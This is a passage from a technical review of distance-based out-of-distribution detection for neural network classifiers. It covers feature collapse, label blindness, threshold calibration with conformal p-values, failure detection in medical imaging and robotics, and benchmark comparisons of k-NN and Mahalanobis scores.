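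The bound can't be right as printed. Suppose the stored vectors are so dense along the first entry that every new input has a neighbour with almost the same first entry. Suppose also that the second entry is 0 for all ID inputs and 0.1 for all OOD inputs. Then ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, so the bound is 0.04. But the ID scores are about 0 and the OOD scores are 0.1, so W₁ is 0.1. The proof seems to apply a bound on squared distances to the distances themselves. A bound proportional to τ instead of τ² would fit this example.

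A more important limitation is that detection can be perfect even when W₁ is small. This happens in the same example, where every OOD input scores higher than every ID input. Multiplying all representations by ten would make W₁ ten times larger but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores. The theorem therefore identifies when the signal is small, but whether it is too small for detection depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and do not claim that they are tight.

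Their measurements also suggest that some of the signal usually remains. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD inputs had more length outside the main directions than ID inputs did. On OOD data from other domains, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 87.44% with k-NN and 91.21% with the Mahalanobis distance, both well above the 50% expected by chance. One would expect the Mahalanobis distance to do better, as it did here, if part of the difference lay in low-variance directions.

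The paper argues that the Mahalanobis distance must fail under the same conditions, because implementations add a constant λ to the variances to keep the calculation stable. This limits the contribution of the low-variance directions to roughly τ²/λ. But with τ² = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that contribution could still be 10, so the argument only works if λ is fairly large relative to τ².

### Restoring features with a teacher

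The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 to teach the classifier features that its own task doesn't require:

1. Run each training image through DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, and subtract the average vector.
2. Remove the directions along which the class means differ. The remaining vector mostly describes variation within classes, such as texture and style.
3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small network that predicts this remaining vector from the classifier's representation. The extra loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.
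4. After training, discard DINOv2 and the small network.

The detector then runs as before, with no extra computation, and the training needs no OOD examples. The next table gives the average FPR95 over the eight datasets, again as the percentage of ID inputs flagged. "Held-out classes" are from the same dataset, but the network was not trained on them.

| Score and OOD data | Ordinary training | Teacher-guided | Supervised contrastive | DINOv2 alone |
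|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, other domains | 34.98 | 22.71 | 44.39 | – |
| Mahalanobis, other domains | 25.55 | 13.94 | 32.02 | 1.09 |
| k-NN, held-out classes | 70.28 | 68.39 | 64.68 | – |
| Mahalanobis, held-out classes | 70.12 | 59.07 | 80.76 | 81.21 |

The gain for other domains is substantial with both scores, but its exact size for k-NN is unclear. The table implies 12.27 points, the abstract gives 12.87, and the text gives a final value of 20.06% instead of 22.71%.

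For held-out classes, k-NN improved by less than two points and still flagged more than two-thirds of ID inputs. This isn't surprising, because the method is designed to remove the class directions from the teacher's vectors. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this kind of detection "largely unsolved".

Supervised contrastive learning gave Sun and colleagues their best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but did worse than ordinary training on other domains. It does no more than ordinary training to make the network keep features that all the classes share.

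The extra training raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 runs, from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses and from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue. Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

A student network can learn from its teacher only the information that the teacher's features preserve. DINOv2's features change little when an image is blurred or noisy, so a student trained this way may not become much better at detecting such corruption. DINOv2 alone still detected OOD inputs from other domains far better than the student did. Anyone with enough compute to run a second network could use DINOv2 to detect these inputs and keep the classifier for its own task.

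### Compact classes

If collapse hurts detection, training that makes classes even more compact might hurt it further. CenterLoss does this by penalising the distance between each representation and its class centre. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. CenterLoss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, but average AUROC over three OOD datasets was lower with it (93.66%) than without it (94.83%).

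This is weak evidence because Ray ran the version without CenterLoss only once, and that run's average AUROC was just 0.35 points above the best of five runs with CenterLoss. Those five runs differed only in their random starting points, and their average AUROCs were between 92.09% and 94.48%.

Besides a Mahalanobis distance, the detector used a cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty, and combined all three in a small network. Ray trained this network on random noise and some house numbers. The OOD test data also included noise and house numbers, though not the same images. On 50 classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had not seen, AUROC was 89.55% with CenterLoss and 90.79% without it. The study did not test CenterLoss with k-NN.

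Training that makes classes more compact worsens detection only if it also moves the OOD representations towards the ID ones. If it halved the spread of the ID representations and left the OOD ones where they were, detection would improve. Measuring compactness on ID data can't show whether the OOD representations have moved.

### Preserving distances during training

An older remedy, distance-preserving training, tries to prevent collapse for all inputs. It requires the encoder to satisfy

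a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants a and b. The left-hand side rules out collapse, because inputs that differ must have representations that differ.

ResNets suit this approach because each of their blocks adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose training limits g so that its output never changes by more than a fraction c of the change in its input. The triangle inequality then gives

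‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖.

With c = 0.5, each block preserves at least half of the distance between any two inputs. These fractions multiply across blocks, so the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 would be guaranteed to preserve only 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of the original distance.

The guarantee also fails where a network reduces the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a continuous mapping from 3,072 numbers to 512 must send some different inputs to the same vector. Those inputs need not be realistic images, which makes the problem less serious.

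The choice of distance is a bigger problem. If x is the raw image, ‖x − x′‖ measures pixel differences, and an encoder that preserved them would bring back the weakness that led researchers to use learned features.

### Label blindness

An encoder trained without class labels isn't driven to keep only the features that separate the classes, but it can also discard features that a detector needs. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the term label blindness in a 2025 paper, give the example of a detector for unfamiliar facial expressions. If the encoder learned to tell photographs apart by whose face they show, its representation may carry no information about the expression.

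Their theorem assumes that an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁. The representation z contains everything the task needs and minimises

I(x; z) − βI(z; y₁),

where y₁ is the answer to the training task and β is a constant. I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The first term penalises storing information about the input, and the second rewards information that is useful for the task. The theorem concludes that I(x₂; z) = 0, so the representation reveals nothing about x₂.

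Suppose a dataset has eight people and four expressions, all equally common and independent of each other. Identifying the person takes three bits, and identifying the expression takes two. If the task is to recognise the person, a representation that stores only the person has a loss of 3 − 3β. One that also stores the expression has a loss of 5 − 3β, which is higher for any β, so the best representation discards the expression.

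Leaving an expression out of the training images doesn't help a distance detector recognise it. If someone removed all the angry faces, the remaining images would still show the same mix of people, so the task and the best representation would stay the same. Angry faces would then have the same distribution of representations as the other faces, and every distance detector would have an AUROC of 50%.

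The logic is sound, but its assumptions are demanding. Yang and colleagues argue that neural networks generally compress their inputs in the required way. But SimCLR's loss has no explicit penalty for storing extra information, and a vector with 2,048 entries has plenty of room for it. The expression could also help SimCLR tell two photographs of the same person apart, so it isn't strictly irrelevant to the task. The network may rarely need it in a batch of mostly different people, and so may learn little about expressions, but we can't work out how little from the theorem.

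When some information about the label remains, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to calculate the lowest possible error rate for predicting the label. With four equally common expressions and no information, the minimum is 75%, the same as guessing. With 0.1 of the two bits needed to identify the expression, it is about 58%. A representation can therefore contain very little information about a label and still allow predictions well above chance, so the conclusion is much weaker when the information is not exactly zero.

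The theorem also applies when labels are available. If the task is to classify facial expressions, the same proof shows that the best representation discards the person's identity, so the detector can't detect that a face belongs to someone new. This is an information-theoretic description of feature collapse. Labels help only when OOD classes differ from ID classes in the same way that the ID classes differ from each other.

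### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Yang and colleagues propose *adjacent OOD detection* to test for label blindness. They randomly select 25% of a dataset's classes as OOD, train on the remaining 75%, and repeat this with three different splits. Since both groups come from the same dataset, the detector can't succeed by relying on a different background or style.

They used three datasets with similar-looking classes: faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car, and 101 dishes. The table also includes their results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The supervised baseline is a classifier with Hendrycks and Gimpel's largest-probability score, and the rotation encoder learned by predicting how far an image had been turned. Values are AUROC in per cent:

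| Method | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, k-NN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis (SSD) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, k-NN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |

On faces and cars, SimCLR with k-NN was barely better than guessing. The same method reached 98.1% to 99.8% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 instead of the held-out classes. A high score on images from another dataset is therefore almost no evidence that a detector can recognise a new class of car.

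But label-free features often contain useful class information, even though nothing in the training guarantees it. On CIFAR-10, whose classes look quite different, SimCLR with k-NN reached 77.6%. Sehwag and colleagues' label-free detector matched the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features when CIFAR-100 was the OOD data.

The supervised baseline also did poorly. Its FPR95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, where guessing would give 95%. The baseline also uses both a different encoder and a different score. A k-NN score on the supervised encoder would have shown how much of the gap comes from the labels.

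Broader pretraining doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, DINOv2 alone had an average AUROC of 62.31% on held-out classes, compared with 72.35% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the dataset in question, both with the Mahalanobis distance. DINOv2 was pretrained on a huge collection of images and separated other domains almost perfectly, but it was worse at recognising new classes within a dataset.

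Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, which builds on CLIP's matching of images with text and needs no training on the ID data. Its AUROC depended strongly on how the captions in its training data used the class names. With the best of its three scores, CLIPN reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, both above the supervised baseline, but only 58.7% on faces. Captions that name a car usually accompany a picture of that car, but images with "angry" in the caption, such as one of an angry fist, often contain no human face.

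Yang and colleagues give two arguments that adjacent OOD inputs can occur in practice. They prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, but this chance may be tiny. Their better argument is that datasets are rarely random samples. A collection of disease images made today can't include a disease that first appears next year, and images of that disease may closely resemble those of known diseases.

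They accept that label blindness doesn't always matter. If a system only has to detect that a patient has some disease, mistaking a new disease for a known one does little harm. They also suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to prevent the failure, but did not test this.

### Unusual features and different distributions

Li and colleagues make a more general objection. Their example of the dogs among the cats is a case of missing information, but they argue that distance would be the wrong measure even if the representation contained the difference. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio

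p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

A distance score estimates only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact ID density flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that flags the largest numbers reaches 92.1%, so even a perfect estimate of the ID density isn't the best possible score here. With enough stored data, k-NN would rank inputs much like the first detector.

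However, the second detector is better only because it uses the fact that OOD inputs tend to be large. If the OOD mean were −2, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the density detector's would stay at 85.5%. When nothing is known about the OOD data, the density of the ID data is sensible to measure. The objection shows that density can't be optimal for every kind of OOD input, but no other fixed score can be either.

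The right level of detail in a representation depends on what the user counts as OOD. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and half the images show dogs and half show cats. Each dog breed is then, on average, a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. If the representation separates the breeds, a density-based detector will score ordinary dogs as more likely to be OOD than ordinary cats, although both are ID. A representation that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would avoid this, but the detector could not use it to recognise a new breed.

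Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ID and OOD features to find out how much information the features of real networks contain for telling the two apart. They treat the classifiers' performance as an upper limit for any feature-based detector, because an ordinary detector never sees OOD features in advance. They used ImageNet as ID data and, for the hardest test, compared it with ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes that are not among ImageNet's thousand. There, the classifiers could not fully separate the two groups, and even with the largest DINOv2 model, their AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect.

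Li and colleagues call this gap "irreducible error", which is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a k-NN score isn't limited in this way. On the same features, even the best of six existing detection scores, which included the largest probability and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, did much worse than these linear classifiers for every model size. The representation therefore contained much of the difference, but the scores did not make good use of it.

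Irrelevant directions explain a large part of this. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between OOD datasets. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. A user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't select the useful directions in advance.

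Describing the ID data more accurately doesn't reliably improve detection, so that accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a distance. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model described the ID features less and less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Müller and Hein, by contrast, had found better detection in the model whose features fitted the Gaussian assumption better.

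A more direct approach is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on OOD examples. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes and cups and skyscrapers as the OOD examples. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that the detector will receive.

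Li and colleagues conclude that using the features of a classifier trained only on ID data is "fundamentally flawed" for OOD detection. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that no such detector can be reliable for every kind of OOD input. These detectors can still work well for particular kinds, as the high AUROCs for many pairs of datasets show. Their main experiments on features used the Mahalanobis distance, so the errors may differ in size for k-NN, although overlap between ID and OOD representations affects both methods.

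Their linear classifier is a useful diagnostic test for anyone with a few hundred examples of the OOD inputs they are worried about. If it can't separate these from ID inputs in the latent space, changing the distance or the coreset is unlikely to help much, and a different encoder is probably necessary. If it separates them easily but the k-NN score does not, the encoder has preserved the difference, and changing the distance makes more sense than changing the encoder.

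## Setting the threshold and interpreting an alarm

A detector needs a threshold distance above which it raises an alarm. A k-NN score of 0.8 may be ordinary for one detector and extreme for another, because the score depends on the encoder, k and the reference set. Practitioners therefore usually score ID images that were not used to build the detector and set the threshold at a high quantile, such as the distance that 95% of these images fall below.

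### Why the scores must come from held-out data

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* takes the quantile from the reference set itself. This requires ignoring each stored vector's match with itself, which is always at a distance of zero. Otherwise, with k = 1, every reference score and the threshold would be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new input.

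A problem remains because the encoder was trained on these images. Training has usually drawn them towards other images of their class, so they tend to lie closer to the stored vectors than new ID images do. This makes the threshold too low, which causes more false alarms than intended. In that paper's experiments with radar images, the threshold was meant to flag 1% of ID images, but four networks flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of 10,000 new ones, depending on the network and k. A rate of 1.6% means 60% more false alarms than planned. Part of the excess may come from the slightly higher radar angle of the new images.

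*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) avoids this by measuring the distances from a separate validation set to the training set and setting the threshold at their 99th percentile. The validation images must all be ID, because OOD images among them raise the threshold, much as defects in the stored data make similar defects look normal.

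A threshold is valid only for the detector whose scores were used to set it. Using a coreset or a larger k raises the scores, so the old threshold would flag more ID inputs. Adding stored vectors has the opposite effect, and a new encoder changes all the distances unpredictably. After any of these changes, the user has to score the held-out images again and reset the threshold.

### Conformal p-values

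A quantile from a limited number of images is only an estimate. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to the output of any model, corrects for this. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. If the n held-out images, called the calibration set, have scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new input has score s, its p-value is

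p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

(Their formula counts the scores below s, because they use low scores for outliers.)

Suppose three of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new input. Then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. A detector that flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 would flag this one.

The rule works because the score of a new ID input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The chance that it is among the five largest is therefore 5%. This requires the 100 inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as is true of independent draws from the same distribution. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), the scoring rule must also be independent of the calibration and test data, so nobody should use the calibration images to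 choose k.

Flagging inputs with p ≤ α is the same as using the calibration score at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the threshold. For 99 images and α = 0.05, that is the 95th score. *DANCE* (2026) uses the same position when it builds sets of plausible labels from nearest neighbours. The calibration set needs at least 19 images to flag inputs at the 5% level and 99 at the 1% level. With ten images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the detector could never flag anything at the 5% level.

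### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a perfectly calibrated threshold doesn't ensure that the detector can distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs. If the representations of both have the same distribution, the detector flags only 5% of the OOD inputs, and the guarantee still holds.

False alarms add up when a user combines several detectors, as with Bhuyan's three encoders. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates k-NN, the local outlier factor and a third detector to a 5% false-alarm rate each, and notes that these guarantees do not cover a filter that accepts an input only if all three detectors accept it. Such a filter could reject up to 15% of ID inputs.

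Even for one detector, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that this average may not help a user whose only set happens to be an unlucky one. The actual rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points with 99 calibration images, and by 0.7 points with 999. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these can make outliers harder to detect.

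The rate is also an average over ID inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which classifies the light spectra of short-lived astronomical events, divides held-out ID spectra into fifths by their anomaly score. The detector accepted everything in the lowest four fifths but only 75.4% of the highest. Sorting by the same score that sets the threshold guarantees this imbalance, but rejections can also be concentrated in a real group. If 2% of patients have implants and the detector flags all of them, the overall rate can still be 5%.

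One remedy is to calibrate the threshold separately for each predicted class, as *ASTRANet* does. Roschewitz and Glocker also use class-specific thresholds, but fall back on the general one for classes with fewer than 20 validation images. Class-specific thresholds don't protect unlabelled groups within a class.

### How many alarms are right

If an input has a p-value of 0.04, about 4% of ID inputs look at least as unusual. This does not mean that the input has a 4% chance of being ID. The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common OOD inputs are.

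Suppose a detector receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is OOD. It has a false-alarm rate of 5% and an FPR95 of 38.5%, about the same as Sun and colleagues' best plain k-NN result on ImageNet. It therefore detects 61.5% of OOD inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | about 62 | about 38 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

About 1.2% of the alarms are correct, which is twelve times the share of OOD inputs in the whole stream. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which inputs to examine first, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to reject an input automatically.

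Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, still only 2% of its alarms would be correct, because it would raise just as many false alarms. Reducing the false alarms requires a higher threshold, which also misses more OOD inputs, and FPR95 doesn't show how many more. If one input in ten were OOD, 58% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

When many inputs arrive together, a user can control the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of rejections that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from small to large and finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most jq/m, where q is the acceptable rate. It then flags the first j inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values,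 on average over calibration sets, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration data.

But the procedure needs a much larger calibration set. To flag 100 of the 100,000 inputs with q = 10%, it needs p-values no larger than 100 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.0001, and conformal p-values can be that small only with at least 9,999 calibration images. Unless the OOD inputs lie farther away than nearly all ID inputs, the procedure may flag nothing.

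### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Most users care about OOD inputs because the network may misclassify them. But a network can classify an unusual input correctly, and it can misclassify an input in the middle of the training data, for example where two classes overlap. Detecting wrong predictions, on ID or OOD inputs, is called *failure detection*.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested whether the same scores are good at both tasks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as OOD data. These additions have no diagnostic value. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with the network's largest class probability, giving AUROC in per cent:

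| Images and network | OOD inputs, largest probability | OOD inputs, Mahalanobis | Wrong predictions, largest probability | Wrong predictions, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

The distance was much better than the probability at finding images with rulers or annotations, but the probability was better at finding wrong diagnoses. On breast images, neither was good at finding wrong diagnoses, and the distance was barely better than guessing. On skin images with the ResNet, the probability was only two points better than the distance at this task.

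Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the distance in an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect. An early layer seems a poor place to look for diagnostic errors, but they report the same pattern for other layers, though they don't give the numbers. They did not test k-NN.

Editing the rulers and annotations out of the images also showed that some diagnoses were correct only with the artefact present. The largest probability often accepted such cases, which makes it look better at detecting failures than it is. Using both scores in sequence left the most reliable set of predictions but rejected more images.

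*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) provides newer evidence, this time with k-NN. Its networks learned to recognise ten kinds of target from simulated radar images with heavy added noise. The next table shows the results for one of the networks with k = 1:

| Test images | Flagged | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
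| Simulated, with noise (ID) | 1.6% | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Real, similar radar angle | 30.2% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| Real, much higher angle | 87.7% | 35.7% | 25.0% |

The detector flagged two-thirds of the noise-free images, although they are easier to classify than the noisy ones and the network got nearly all of them right. It flagged far fewer of the real images at a similar angle, but the network made many more mistakes on them. The share of images flagged is therefore a bad guide to which dataset the network will misclassify more often, and the paper concludes that OOD detection is not a good proxy for the model's performance.

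However, an alarm did give some information about accuracy within each dataset. The network was less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones in all four rows of the table, and the same was true in 14 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset. Some of these comparisons are weak because they rest on few images. For example, the network in the table accepted only 14 of the real images from the higher angle.

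Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, found distance more useful for predicting errors. They accept a prediction only if enough ImageNet training images lie within a certain distance of the new image in a separate encoder's latent space. For one vision transformer, accuracy without rejection was 69.6%. The average accuracy over rejection levels from none to 90% works out at about 83% with DINOv2 as the encoder, compared with about 76% with a small, older encoder.

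Kazanskii and Kasianov tuned the distance and the number of neighbours to maximise the gain in accuracy, using labelled images from the same new dataset as this test set. A threshold set from unlabelled ID scores uses no information about errors. Their test images also belonged to the classifier's own classes and came from a dataset built to resemble ImageNet. Distance from the training data can therefore predict errors, but whether it does depends on how the inputs have changed and has to be checked with labels.

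Some distance scores are designed to detect prediction errors more directly. The Trust Score, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes among earlier methods, compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. An input at distance 0.9 from the predicted class and 0.3 from another class is suspicious, even if 0.3 is an ordinary distance to the training data.

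### Estimating accuracy without labels

Distance can also help estimate a model's accuracy on a whole set of new inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker start from a method that uses only confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled ID data so that the share of inputs below the threshold equals the error rate. On new data, it counts inputs below the threshold as wrong and the rest as correct. This tends to overestimate accuracy when the data have changed, because networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data.

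Their correction also counts an input as wrong if its average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours exceeds the 99th percentile of such distances in the validation set. If 800 of 1,000 new images have sufficient confidence but 100 of those exceed the distance threshold, the accuracy estimate falls from 80% to 70%. Across 13 classification tasks, including animals, satellite images and tissue samples, the best version reduced the average error of the estimates by a median of 27% compared with the strongest earlier method.

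The assumption that all distant inputs are misclassified can also fail badly. In the extreme case of the noise-free radar images, 66.2% were flagged, so a similar rule would estimate an accuracy of at most 33.8%, but the actual accuracy was 98.4%. The correction works on average because the shifts in these tasks mostly reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

### Streams and drift

A robot or camera produces a stream of inputs, each similar to the one before. If a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate on each check made 50 independent checks during a task, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of successful runs. Because consecutive inputs are similar, the checks aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

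In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrate on complete runs of a robot's task. Their threshold at each moment is the mean score of successful runs plus a margin, so it is higher in phases of the task where scores are normally higher. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. The exchangeable units are now the runs, so 50 runs with 100 images each count as 50 calibration examples, not 5,000.

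The guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. In simulation, a threshold from the original setting still worked after the camera moved by 10 centimetres. But on real robots, most of the scores tested flagged too many successful runs, sometimes nearly all of them, when a towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula or had a new colour. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting can restore the guarantee, but it requires collecting those runs first.

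Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, since Xu and colleagues report that successful runs in the changed settings were often slow or jerky. In other cases, the robot copes with a new situation. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a detector much like a small coreset, which measured the distance from the robot's current representation to the nearest of several cluster centres. Only 24% of successful runs finished without an alarm.

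Their own method raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain, both over several recent steps. It caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successful runs. These results use a separate quantile as the threshold at each moment, which their guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that is covered, like that of Xu and colleagues, the method passed 84% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. They had only ten calibration runs per task for the two real robots, too few for a conformal threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11.

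Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) got an even worse result in *PREFAIL* when they tested five of Xu and colleagues' scores on a robot that carries objects on a tray at top speed. All five, including the distance to cluster centres, flagged every run. Shangguan and colleagues take this as evidence that OOD scores can't cope with fast motion, but the calibration probably failed as well. A conformal threshold calibrated on successful runs of the same kind has to pass most new successful runs, however poor the score is.

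Slow changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, are harder to notice because no single input looks very different from the last. Monitoring the share of flagged inputs can help reveal them. Among 1,000 independent ID inputs, a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of 7, so 80 alarms would be a clear warning. But if the 1,000 inputs are video frames from 20 scenes, and the detector flags either all or none of a scene's 50 frames, the standard deviation is 49, and a count around 80 would be unremarkable.

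Combining the p-values of many inputs into one test can also mislead, even when the inputs are independent. All the p-values come from the same calibration set, so an unlucky set biases them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs.

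Regularly resetting the threshold on recent inputs keeps the number of alarms steady, but it can hide the change that the detector should report. Suppose 10% of the recent inputs are OOD and they all score higher than the ID inputs. A new threshold at the 95th percentile would accept half of the OOD inputs. Someone has to check that the recent inputs are still ID before using them to reset the threshold.

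## How the scores compare across benchmarks and kinds of data

Storing and searching training vectors takes memory and time, so a distance score should rank inputs better than scores computed directly from the classifier's outputs. The simplest of these is the largest class probability. Another is the *energy score*, log Σ exp(ℓ_c), where ℓ_c is the network's output for class c before softmax. Adding 5 to every ℓ_c leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5, so the energy score keeps information that softmax removes.

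Differences in results can be attributed to the scores alone only if every score uses the same network. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer on each of five small datasets and computed all the scores from each trained network. The average cosine distance to the ten nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than the largest class probability in all 12 combinations of network and dataset pair.

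The gain of k-NN over the largest class probability varied a lot. For the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, AUROC was 80.4% with k-NN and 78.6% with the largest probability. With pictures of clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, AUROC was 94.5% with k-NN and 73.7% with the largest probability. Adding the class probabilities to the vectors before measuring distance made almost no difference.

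Kuan and Mueller tested only datasets with at most 100 classes, and results on ImageNet are quite different. They therefore go too far in saying they would hesitate to recommend any detector based only on a classifier's predictions.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers nearly 40 methods and four ID datasets. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and repeated this three times. For ImageNet, they used a public ResNet-50. They chose settings such as k on held-out ID images and a separate set of OOD images. They then averaged the test AUROC separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

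The next table shows some of the results, in per cent, for scores applied to an ordinary classifier. ASH sets the smaller entries of the representation to zero before the network computes its class scores.

| ID data and OOD group | Largest probability | ASH | k-NN | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 75.27 | 90.64 | 89.80 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 78.49 | 92.96 | 92.20 |
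| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 | 82.38 | 81.57 | 82.57 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 | 93.90 | 93.16 | 88.06 |
| ImageNet, near | 76.02 | 78.17 | 71.10 | 76.99 |
| ImageNet, far | 85.23 | 95.74 | 90.18 | 86.38 |

k-NN beat the largest probability on far-OOD data every time, by 2 to 5 points. On near-OOD data, it was ahead by almost 3 points on CIFAR-10 but behind by almost 5 on ImageNet. Of the 19 scores that Zhang and colleagues applied to the ImageNet classifier, k-NN came 15th on near-OOD data and seventh on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 it had come first and second.

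These 2023 results contradict any general claim that distance-based scores outperform scores based on the network's outputs. A detector that looked best on CIFAR-10 could be a poor choice for ImageNet, while ASH looked best on ImageNet but was a poor choice for CIFAR-10.

### CORE and the comparison of 2026

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared their new score with 16 existing ones on five combinations of network and ID dataset, each with eight OOD datasets. They computed each network's representations once and used them for every score.

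Their own score, CORE, uses both the output and the representation. It splits the representation z into a part that points along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a remainder:

z = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w + z⊥.

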